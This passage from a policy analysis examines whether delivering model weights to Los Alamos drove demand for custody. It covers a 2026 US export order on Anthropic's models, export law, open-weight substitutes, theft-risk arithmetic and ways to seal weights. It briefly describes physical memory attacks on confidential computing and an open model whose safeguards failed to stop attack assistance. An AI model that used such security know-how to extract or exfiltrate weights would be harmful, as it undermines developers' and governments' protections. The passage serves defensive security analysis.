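It also helped that one party controlled the F-35 code, so no ally could get it from a rival supplier. A customer that wants model weights can try several developers. The US government could take similar control of deliveries abroad. Its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that it will cut off foreign access to particular models. If it barred deliveries to foreign customers, an American developer could refuse an ally without having to defend the decision as its own, and its American rivals would have to refuse too.

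A restriction on foreign access would not stop developers from giving weights to an American bank. Developers would have to refuse the bank on their own, knowing that a competitor might accept. They would be more likely to keep refusing if they could offer a substitute that met most of the bank's needs, as the Pentagon did with its upgrade facility. A sealed copy might be enough, unless the bank wants to retrain the model freely or keep it after the contract ends.

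## What allies, sovereign clouds and large enterprises have asked for

In January 2025, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a plan to deliver model weights to the laboratory. If that delivery made other customers want weights, more of them should then have asked for a copy they could run themselves, and some should have cited the laboratory. Between then and December 2026, foreign governments, cloud operators and companies did seek more control over the AI they use, but developers publicly offered them mostly services hosted closer to where they are.

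There is little public evidence because governments and banks negotiate in private. There is no well-known case of a customer citing Los Alamos as a precedent, but a ministry that did so in a meeting with OpenAI would have had little reason to announce it.

### Allied and partner governments

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme for foreign governments, on 7 May 2025, the same month it delivered o3. It offered to help partner countries build data centres and to provide versions of ChatGPT adapted to their languages and public services, in coordination with the US government. OpenAI said that many countries had asked for their own version of Stargate, the American data-centre project it had announced in January with Oracle and SoftBank. The American precedent these governments cited was therefore a building programme, not a government's copy of a model.

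The first project under the programme was Stargate UAE, which the partners announced on 22 May 2025. The Emirati company G42 would build a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Any OpenAI model that serves users from the cluster needs a copy of its weights there. But the administrators would work for the developer or its cloud partner, so this is a hosted deployment in another country.

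In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications to foreign buyers. A buyer can use a model in one of these packages without receiving a readable copy of it, since an American company can run the data centre. The programme shows that the US government wants allies to use American models, which gives developers a reason to deploy abroad that is unrelated to the delivery of weights to Los Alamos.

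Foreign demand for one particular model is easiest to see with Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic limited this model to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in software, an initiative it called Project Glasswing. In June 2026 it let more organisations in, partly to make amends with Europeans, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank. It also gave access to the South Korean company SK Telecom. The White House objected that the company had ties to China, and Anthropic revoked the access at once, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*

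Both disputes were over permission to use Mythos, not possession of its weights. A foreign government that could not count on access to the model was poorly placed to demand the weights. It may also have had little interest in them, because a model that finds software flaws is most useful while it is ahead of the models attackers have, and a hosted service gets the next version sooner.

### Sovereign clouds

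A sovereign cloud is a cloud service designed to keep data and machines under the control of a given state's law and operators rather than a foreign company. OpenAI's clearest move toward one is OpenAI for Germany, a public-sector service it announced with the German software company SAP in September 2025 and planned to launch in 2026. The service would run on Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's Azure technology.

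If the models run on Delos's machines, as the plan suggests, a German company will administer copies of OpenAI's weights. That would be the closest allied counterpart to the American classified clouds, where a contractor holds the weights for government users. It is unclear whether Delos's administrators could read the weights or whether Microsoft's software would prevent it. SAP had been working towards a sovereign cloud on Microsoft's technology since 2022, so German demand for one came well before Los Alamos.

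In June 2025, Microsoft set out several other arrangements for Europe, which differ in who runs them. Microsoft runs its ordinary European regions itself, with staff living in Europe overseeing access. Customers can also install a version of Azure on their own premises, and national partners such as Delos and the French company Bleu run separate clouds. Having Azure on its premises does not necessarily give a customer a closed frontier model there, because Microsoft can offer the cloud software without every model it hosts itself.

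Amazon has kept more of the administration for itself. Its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, is separate from its other regions and is run by Amazon employees based in the EU. Amazon also seems to run the machines in AI Factories, which offers Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in customers' buildings. Either service protects European customers against a foreign administrator without making them custodians.

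European worries about American suppliers were shaping these offers before o3 reached Los Alamos. RUSI recounts that after Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025, Microsoft promised Europeans that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. Microsoft would have made that promise only if customers were asking what would happen in that case.

### Banks and other companies

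Banks were running commercial models on their own machines, or arranging to, before they could have learned anything from Los Alamos. BNP Paribas signed a multi-year agreement for Mistral's commercial models in July 2024, and in June 2025 it announced an internal service that runs Mistral's models in its own data centres. HSBC announced a similar agreement in December 2025 to host Mistral's models itself. Both banks chose a developer that already sold its models this way, so neither had to persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to make an exception.

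Banks also have legal reasons to worry about depending on a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have exit plans for technology services that support critical functions. A bank can meet that duty by arranging a second supplier, so the law doesn't oblige it to hold weights. But the law gives the bank's lawyers a reason to ask what happens if the supplier withdraws, whether or not anyone else has been given the weights.

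Other regulated companies have accepted hosted models or sealed copies. Google announced on-premises Gemini in April 2025, before the o3 delivery, and its early customers included a telecoms company. Anthropic has worked through intermediaries, announcing partnerships with Tata Consultancy Services, which will build products on Claude for clients in finance and healthcare, and with DXC, which will integrate Claude into systems that banks and airlines use. Under these partnerships, banks may use Claude without having its weights on their premises.

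It is hard to find a bank that publicly asked OpenAI, Google or Anthropic for a readable copy of a frontier model and was refused. Some may have asked privately. Others may have found that a sealed copy, or a less capable model from Mistral, was good enough.

### The export-control order of June 2026

Fear of being cut off is the main rival explanation for customers' interest in holding weights, and a US government order in June 2026 gave them good reason for that fear. The order concerned Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed and went to a limited group, while Fable 5 was on general sale.

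Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Government testers had reportedly examined it beforehand, and Transformer reports that nobody told the company not to release it. Amazon's researchers then got the model to disclose flaws in some software. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on a call with administration officials, who were alarmed. The officials reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor, and Trump approved export controls.

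The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using either model inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

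The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the flaw was. Anthropic understood the method to mainly involve asking Fable to read some code and fix its faults, which it said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also do. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to repair or withdraw the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk and not on a phone call. The government has not published that assessment, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement.

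Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that about 100 organisations regained access, and that Anthropic described them as American bodies that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the licence requirement altogether, ending a standoff that Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) put at 18 days. Customers began to get Fable 5 back on 1 July.

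Hosting a model in a foreign customer's own country would not have protected that customer from this order, because Commerce defined its targets by nationality. The definition also covers organisations incorporated outside the United States, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Under a similar order, OpenAI would have to tell Delos to stop serving OpenAI's models to German ministries. Delos could still be physically able to serve them, and would have to choose between complying with OpenAI and continuing to supply the ministries.

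A sealed copy would protect a customer from Washington only if the customer could keep running it against the developer's will. The connected version of on-premises Gemini shuts down half an hour after its link to Google's checks fails, so an order to Google could disable it about as quickly as a hosted model. Customers who fear being cut off therefore have most reason to want the kind of copy that developers have been least willing to give them.

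### How foreign governments responded

Foreign leaders mostly responded by asking for reliable access. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed American recognition of AI's dangers but called the decision "in some regards strictly nationalist". India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that democratic countries must have access. Transformer reported that leaders at the G7 summit that month discussed a "trusted access" scheme that would guarantee them the use of models like Mythos. RUSI says the leaders did not discuss the order itself and reached no firm conclusion.

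In those reported remarks, neither Macron nor Modi asked for weights or mentioned Los Alamos. They may have settled for a guarantee of access, which is easier for the United States to give and to withdraw, because they judged that Washington would never allow them to have the weights. They may also have noticed that a copy of the weights would protect them from losing that model but not from falling behind, since the United States could still block the next version.

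Some governments wanted ownership and chose models of their own. RUSI describes a European Commission package to support home-grown AI tools and infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK announced plans for the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI thinks the order strengthened the case for such projects, but it cannot have started all of them. Chile's president had already announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February, and a Commission package takes much longer than a few days to prepare.

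The order also helped Mistral, which reportedly saw an opportunity for models that customers can deploy without depending on an American supplier. Customers who choose such models move towards holding copies of the weights, though not those of Fable or GPT.

On this evidence, the fear of being cut off explains three things that the delivery of weights to Los Alamos does not explain well: why Europeans were asking about continuity in April 2025, why interest in independence rose in June 2026, and why customers turned to suppliers outside Washington's control.

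A weaker version of the precedent argument, that special treatment for the American government can change what allies want, has some support. Ten days before the Fable order, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before anyone else. RUSI argues that this privilege leaves Europeans feeling excluded and encourages them to build their own models. But RUSI is describing early access, which the government can have without holding weights.

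### What the law says about sending weights abroad

A developer that sends weights to an ally is exporting technology, but one that only answers the ally's prompts may not be. Rozenshtein, a law professor, calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself. A hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and only its answers cross the border.

Harvard Law Review doubts that the Fable order was lawful, because chatting with Fable may not count as a release of controlled technology. US rules treat such a release to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But someone who chats with Fable never sees its weights, design or source code. The rules also distinguish source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, which a computer executes. Releasing object code inside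 the country is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. But the same could be said of object code. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it. These doubts would not help a developer that wanted to ship the weights themselves. The government's legal position is therefore strongest on deliveries abroad, although in June it cut off access to a hosted model.

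The United States briefly had a specific export control on model weights. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added a control on the weights of what the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control bureau, called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, unless their weights were public. A developer would have needed authorisation to send a covered model to a foreign customer.

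Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. Many people thought the rule was gone, and both Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review mistakenly write as if Trump had already rescinded it.

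The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of advanced weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule, since it was still legally in effect and the government has five years to bring a case. A cautious developer could have declined a foreign request for this reason alone. Google still sold Gemini for use in Singapore and Japan, though the models it sent may have been too small for the rule to cover.

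Commerce rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. The new rule removes the control on weights and a related provision on items made abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). US export law therefore no longer lists advanced weights as a separate controlled item. Other restrictions still apply, such as those on embargoed countries and military-intelligence users, and Commerce can send a developer another letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

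The same rule tightened chip controls, which may shape custody more than the old control on weights did. Buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for advanced AI chips. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore install a server in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean ministry can buy one. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, unless everyone involved is on a pre-approved list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to close a loophole for remote use of chips in third countries, and does not mention custody of models. But a customer cannot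 run a delivered model without chips, so in those countries the rule favours hosting by an American company.

### Who decides in Washington

The White House has also gained influence over who may use the most capable models, regardless of the law on weights. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites CNBC's sources, who said in July 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the lists of partners that receive their cyber models. The sources were anonymous, and a White House official denied their account and called participation voluntary. But the removal of SK Telecom shows that an informal objection can be enough to exclude a partner. S&P Global reported that Kessler told Congress the government had "tools at our disposal" for companies that did not cooperate, which makes the threat behind the voluntary arrangement fairly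 plain.

If all American developers need permission from the same office to deliver weights abroad, an allied ministry gains nothing by playing them off against each other. This control could prevent one delivery abroad from leading to others, much as sole control of the F-35 source code helped the Pentagon refuse to share it with its partners.

But the US government has its own reasons to approve these requests. It is promoting exports of American AI, and it could offer a model's weights in exchange for an ally's help on trade or defence. An ally also has more leverage with the US government than with OpenAI, because it can bargain with things like military bases and shared intelligence. And a government's decision sets a stronger precedent than a company's, because once Washington has approved a delivery to Britain, Japan can ask why it is trusted less.

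American policy on AI exports has also changed too often to limit them reliably. The Commerce Department announced a licence requirement for weights in January 2025 and stopped enforcing it in May. It blocked two hosted models in June 2026, lifted the block 18 days later, and formally abolished the requirement on weights in November. A developer that relied on the law to refuse an ally weights in 2025 would now need another reason.

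Government control probably makes a commercial race to deliver weights abroad less likely, but makes a few deliveries chosen for diplomatic reasons more likely. The state gains a say in the decision, but the developer still has to agree to a delivery before the state can veto it. Government control would also do little to stop a delivery to an American bank. Even if Commerce required a licence for the model, the bank would only have to keep foreign employees from accessing the file, which would be inconvenient but feasible. European and Chinese developers could still supply anyone their own governments allowed.

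### Open-weight models as a substitute

Customers who want a copy that nobody can withdraw can download an open-weight model, which relieves some of the pressure on developers to deliver closed ones. Makers of open-weight models have been quick to benefit from American restrictions. In the week after the Fable order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, and claimed it was at the frontier. In July another Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, matched or beat Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web. One benchmark doesn't establish that the models are equally good, and RUSI judges that closed models still have an advantage in the most demanding work on exploiting software flaws.

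Singapore has tried both closed and open-weight models. Some of its agencies were early customers for on-premises Gemini, and its national AI programme builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. A government that uses a Chinese model avoids American export controls but may worry about how the developer trained it. Mistral, which is based in France, offers Europeans an alternative.

American companies now argue publicly for letting customers hold weights, as long as the models are open. In July 2026 more than 200 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SAP but not Anthropic, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter argues that open weights save customers from being locked into one provider and let them run models wherever they need to. It also concedes that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them.

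A bank could use much of this letter to argue for a copy of GPT-6, since it would have the same worries about lock-in with a closed model. OpenAI could reply that it publishes open models to address those worries. That reply is convincing while the open models are good enough for the bank's work, but less so if they fall further behind GPT-6. No large bank signed the letter, and most of the signatories are technology companies that would gain from cheap models, so it is weak evidence of what regulated firms would demand.

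### What the sequence supports

The dates matter because a delivery cannot have caused a request that came before anyone knew of it.

| Date | Event | Who administers the machines | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | BNP Paribas signs for Mistral's commercial models | The bank, for the models it hosts | Control of data |
| January 2025 | OpenAI and Los Alamos announce their plan; the US issues its rule on weights | The laboratory | Weapons research; national security |
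| April 2025 | Google announces on-premises Gemini; Microsoft makes its promise to Europe | The customer or Google; Microsoft | Rules on data; fear of being cut off |
| May 2025 | o3 reaches Los Alamos; OpenAI for Countries and Stargate UAE begin; Commerce stops enforcing the rule on weights | The laboratory; OpenAI and Oracle in the UAE | Countries want their own Stargate |
| September 2025 | OpenAI and SAP announce a German service | Probably Delos | German control of public data |
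| December 2025 | HSBC signs with Mistral | The bank | Control of data |
| June 2026 | The US blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days; G7 leaders discuss trusted access | Anthropic and its cloud partners | Fear of being cut off |
| July 2026 | Technology companies sign the open-weights letter | Whoever downloads the model | Lower costs and less lock-in |
| November 2026 | The US abolishes its rule on weights and tightens control of chips | American hosts favoured in some countries | Keeping chips from China |

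The order of events doesn't support the claim that delivering o3 to Los Alamos caused these requests. The banks' interest in running models themselves, Germany's sovereign cloud and Google's on-premises product all began before that delivery, and the later events have better explanations. The overlap in May 2025 can fairly be called a coincidence, when OpenAI was expanding its business with governments both at home and abroad.

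The public record is too weak to show that delivering weights to Los Alamos had no effect. Allied weapons laboratories, such as Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, have the best claim to similar treatment, but they are also the least likely to publish their requests. If one of them asked for the same terms as Los Alamos, that would be much better evidence of a precedent than anything a bank or a sovereign cloud has done so far.

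## How additional custodians change the risk of theft

Delivering weights to a customer, for whatever reason, gives thieves one more organisation to steal them from. RAND lists targeting extra, less secure copies among 38 ways to steal a model, because a thief who steals one can avoid the developer's own defences. The added risk depends mainly on who holds the new copy and how carefully they protect it, and much less on how many copies exist.

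A company that serves a popular model may hold thousands of copies of its weights, one for each group of chips that answers requests. The same staff, guards and software protect all of them, so the extra copies do little to help a thief, who must defeat the same controls to steal even one. A new custodian has its own administrators, building, network, suppliers and backups, and a thief could steal the weights through any of these even if the developer's defences hold.

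Extra administrators may greatly increase the risk of theft. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them is cut to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. If the first group is right, a second custodian's staff could fill many of those few places.

### The chance of at least one theft

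Suppose custodian *i* has a chance *p*ᵢ of losing the weights in a given year, and that one custodian's losses have no bearing on another's. The chance that nobody loses them is the product of all the (1 − *p*ᵢ) terms, so the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ)

Nobody has published reliable values for *p*ᵢ, so the figures in this table are purely illustrative.

| Who holds the weights | Calculation | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
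|---|---|---|
| A developer at 2% | 1 − 0.98 | 2.0% |
| The developer and five custodians at 1% each | 1 − 0.98 × 0.99⁵ | 6.8% |
| The developer and one custodian at 10% | 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 | 11.8% |
| The developer, four custodians at 1% and one at 10% | 1 − 0.98 × 0.99⁴ × 0.90 | 15.3% |

One careless custodian adds more risk than five careful ones. In the last row, halving the careless custodian's risk to 5% would cut the total risk to 10.6%, while taking the weights away from all four careful custodians would cut it only to 11.8%. A developer can therefore reduce the risk of theft more by improving security at its worst site than by giving the weights to fewer careful customers.

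The formula also means that a new custodian adds risk even if it is safer than the developer. If a laboratory with a 0.5% risk joins a developer with a 2% risk, the total rises to about 2.5%. Someone who defends the Los Alamos delivery because the laboratory is better guarded than OpenAI may have shown that the added risk is small, but not that it is zero. Better security at the laboratory would reduce the total only if OpenAI moved its weights there instead of copying them.

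A fixed *p*ᵢ for each site is a simplification, because thieves choose their targets. If a developer improves its security, some attackers will turn to a customer with the same weights and weaker defences. The careless custodian's risk of theft might then rise from 10% to 12%, although nothing at that site has changed.

### Shared suppliers and shared flaws

Many custodians buy the same servers and run the same software, so their risks of theft are not independent. An attacker who finds a flaw in either may be able to use it at every site that has it.

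If each custodian's risk stays the same, shared flaws lower the chance of at least one theft. For example, if half of each careful custodian's 1% comes from a flaw that all five share, that flaw counts once in the total instead of five times, and the chance of at least one theft falls from 6.8% to about 4.9%. In the extreme case, if the custodians lose the weights only in years when the developer does too, the total is the developer's 2%.

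Shared equipment probably raises each custodian's own risk of theft. RAND points out that states build hacking tools once and use them repeatedly, so another operation costs them far less than the first. A flaw in a server that twenty custodians use is worth much more effort to find than a flaw in a server that only one uses. Shared equipment also means that a developer who underestimates a flaw in that server underestimates the risk at all twenty sites.

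The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* partly addresses this risk by requiring at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, on a network link between two secure facilities. A fault in one company's product would then not be enough to expose the traffic.

### Whether a government copy adds much

There is a good case that a copy at a classified site adds little risk, because such sites have some protections that private companies cannot easily get. The draft SL5 standard questions whether private vetting of staff is good enough against the top state attackers, and suggests that companies may need the government's help. A weapons laboratory already has security-cleared staff. Government agencies and their contractors can also use encryption devices that the National Security Agency has certified to a higher standard than the draft sets for companies.

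Developers' own security is uneven. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, while others have made no public security commitments. If a developer's own risk of theft were 5% a year, giving the weights to a laboratory with a 0.5% risk would raise the total to about 5.5%. The developer could more than offset that increase by reducing its own risk to 4%.

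The case against a government copy is that spies already want to get into places like Los Alamos. RAND's feasibility scores are for a single operation, and RAND warns that many attempts raise the chance that one will succeed. In an invented example, each operation against a laboratory has a 0.1% chance of success and the laboratory faces 50 a year, so its annual risk is 4.9%. A company with defences ten times worse has a 1% chance of losing its weights in each operation, but if it faces only two a year, its annual risk is 2.0%. A much better guarded site can therefore still be more likely to lose its weights.

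Even organisations that invest heavily in security have suffered severe breaches, and RAND's examples include several US intelligence agencies. A foreign service that had spent years getting into a weapons laboratory could try to take the model too, with little extra effort. But it might leave the model alone, because moving terabytes of data is easier to notice than moving a few documents, and a spy with access to nuclear secrets may not want to risk that access for a model that is already becoming outdated.

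A theft from a classified site may also stay secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is weak evidence that none has happened, because many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A weapons laboratory has more reason than most victims to keep a theft secret. Unless the laboratory's agreement requires it to report a theft to OpenAI, the company might never learn that o3 had been stolen, and so could not warn anyone or prepare for misuse.

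The risk at Los Alamos was probably highest in the first months, when o3 was most valuable and Venado may not yet have been on a classified network.

Companies and foreign cloud operators are a bigger worry than American weapons laboratories. The Mistral leak came from a customer's employee, and businesses don't usually vet their staff the way a weapons laboratory does. Regulation might also miss these customers, because the compliance regimes that Mitch and colleagues propose apply to companies that develop AI. A bank that only holds a copy could fall outside them unless legislators wrote the rules to cover anyone who holds the weights.

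With a foreign custodian, the thief could be the custodian's own government. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal weights in secret, but it warns that weights will be much harder for companies to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations at home. A developer that delivers weights abroad therefore has to assess the host government as well as the customer.

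### How a stolen copy loses value

A stolen model is worth less once anyone can download an equally good one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses an index combining many benchmarks to estimate that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

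At either lag, a free model would have matched o3 by about the autumn of 2025, a few months after the weights reached Los Alamos. But the real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compares results on public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same is true of Epoch AI's index, a stolen model would keep its lead for closer to eight months than four.

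The age of a copy affects how much a theft matters. If a custodian with a 1% annual risk of theft receives a new model and never updates it, the chance that the model is stolen during its four-month lead is about 0.3%. If the custodian receives every new model on release, it always has something worth stealing, and the full 1% applies. Frequent updates would therefore make a theft more harmful. A laboratory that still had only o3 would now add very little to the danger.

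Dangerous capabilities may keep their value longer than general ability does. A company that stole a model to compete with its developer would lose its advantage as soon as rivals had something better. A criminal who stole one to break into hospitals could keep using it after better models came out, because it would only need to be good enough for that job. The criminal's advantage mostly disappears when an equally capable model is free to download. It may also shrink if defenders use newer models to fix the hospitals' security flaws first.

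A stolen model probably keeps its lead in hacking for longer than its general lead, but that extra time seems to be shrinking. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put open-weight models six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, longer than their general lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

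The gap on the hardest tasks can also be larger than the average suggests. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models and could not complete the hardest levels, although it beat the other Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. A thief can therefore already download a model that won't refuse, and would steal a closed model for its greater skill.

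### Sealing a copy that someone else holds

A developer can reduce the risk of theft from a custodian by making the weights unreadable on the custodian's machines. Encrypting the stored file isn't enough, because an ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. The decrypted weights then sit in memory, where the operating system or someone with physical access can read them (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

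Confidential computing keeps the weights protected while the machine is using them. In general terms, a sealed delivery could work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends the file to the customer and keeps the key.
2. The customer's machine creates a protected area, which its chips encrypt with keys that the operating system never has.
3. The chips record what software they have loaded in that area and sign the record with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This is attestation.
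4. The developer compares the record with the software it approved. If they match, it sends the decryption key to the protected area.
5. The machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area, and answers prompts without letting its administrators see them.

The key can also expire, so the model stops unless the developer renews it. This is fairly simple on a connected machine, but an air-gapped machine would need a clock that its owner cannot wind back, and someone would have to carry each new key inside. An expiring key limits what a thief gains from stealing the whole machine, but it can't help once the thief has an unencrypted copy of the weights.

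Companies can use confidential computing now. In 2024, RAND reported that its experts overwhelmingly agreed it was the right next step for protecting weights, but said it was not ready for production. By 2026, Asad and Grunseid could run large models on eight NVIDIA Blackwell chips while losing about 1% to 3% of output. Poor configurations lost 30% to 40%, and training lost 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection would withstand an attack.

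Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, say that closed-model developers can already use confidential computing to run models on hardware they don't own while keeping control of the weights. Google's connected on-premises product is one commercial example. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security assessments to AI companies and governments, and they disclose that Irregular could profit if people followed some of the paper's recommendations.

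The main weakness is that a customer always has physical access to a machine on its own premises. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. In both, the attacker fits a small device between a computer's memory modules and their slots. Until the key changes, the processor encrypts the same data at the same address to the same result every time, and the attacker can use these repetitions to extract secrets. A software update can't fix this because the processor itself has to change.

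*TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded sites, such as cloud companies' data centres, resist these attacks better because attackers can't reach the machines. That reassures a developer whose model runs in Amazon's building, but much less so when the customer owns the building and is the party the seal is supposed to stop. A laboratory's guards won't stop the laboratory itself from opening a server, even if they can keep foreign spies away.

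The protection on AI chips has similar limits. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security review of NVIDIA's system, says the system isn't designed to stop sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip's packaging to probe the connections inside. The SL5 standard says some of the protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the main processor's protected area. An attack on the main processor might therefore expose a model even if the AI chips themselves were secure.

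### Weight enclaves and secure modules

The SL5 standard proposes a more secure way to hold weights, called a weight enclave, which is an isolated network for the few systems that need direct access to a model. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and no network may directly connect two enclaves. Only software that the organisation has tested and signed can run inside, so engineers can't write new code there. At least two authorised people must be present at all times.

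The enclave's most distinctive protection is a physical limit on how fast data can leave. A model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, so a narrow connection can carry the answers while making the weights very slow to steal. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second, which is enough for more than 15,000 words of text a second. Copying the weights out would take about 116 days, even if the thief used the entire connection and nobody noticed. By then, an open-weight model might have caught up. Under the standard, each organisation chooses its own limit.

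The standard allows an organisation to have enclaves at several facilities, so it wouldn't rule out one at a customer's site. But every additional site would need its own guarded building, signed software and vetted staff. Few banks would want to pay for that, though a weapons laboratory may have much of it already. The limit on outgoing data can stop an outside hacker or a lone employee, but a custodian that decides to copy the weights can remove the limit.

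Stopping the custodian itself from stealing the weights would take something like what Gekker and colleagues call a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant box that stores the weights and does all the computing inside. It would have no operating system to attack and only a minimal connection for prompts and answers. Banks already protect cryptographic keys in similar devices, but those contain much simpler chips than a large model needs. Gekker and colleagues think a complete module is probably several years away. They cite estimates of 18 months to four years just to develop tamper resistance that would hold against the most capable states.

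| Protection | Whom it can stop | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption in use, with attestation | Administrators trying to read the weights through software | Available now, but vulnerable to physical attack |
| Expiring keys | A customer or thief trying to keep a sealed machine running | Practical with a network link, harder across an air gap |
| Weight enclave | Outside hackers and lone insiders trying to copy the weights | Parts are available now; the standard aims for full SL5 by 2028 or 2029 |
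| Secure weight module | A custodian with plenty of time and physical access | Still research |

None of these protections prevents distillation, because the customer still sees the model's answers. Customers of a hosted model can also attempt it, but the hosting company can watch for suspicious patterns of requests. On a customer's air-gapped machine, only the customer can see those patterns.

### Verifying an international agreement

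Extra custodians could also make it harder to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI chips in fewer places, so that inspectors have fewer facilities to monitor and secure. Inspectors could count a random sample of chips at each site and use cameras to check that nobody moves them. Automatic reporting by the chips would require fewer visits, but the paper estimated that secure versions were at least two years away.

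How much a delivery adds to inspectors' work depends on what the agreement restricts. If it only requires countries to declare their AI chips, delivering o3 to Los Alamos adds nothing, because inspectors would have to count the chips in Venado, the lab's supercomputer, whether or not they ran o3. The delivery also adds roughly nothing under a ban on large training runs, since Venado could already be used for training before o3 arrived.

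An agreement restricting the use of a particular model would be much harder to verify with more custodians, because inspectors would need to know who had the weights and what each custodian was doing with them. If the agreement required everyone to delete the model, each custodian would have to prove that it had kept no backup, which is close to impossible because anyone with access can copy the file. A nuclear weapons laboratory would be especially difficult to inspect. Nuclear treaties offer some precedent for shared monitoring, but the United States would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors examine the computers it uses for weapons research.

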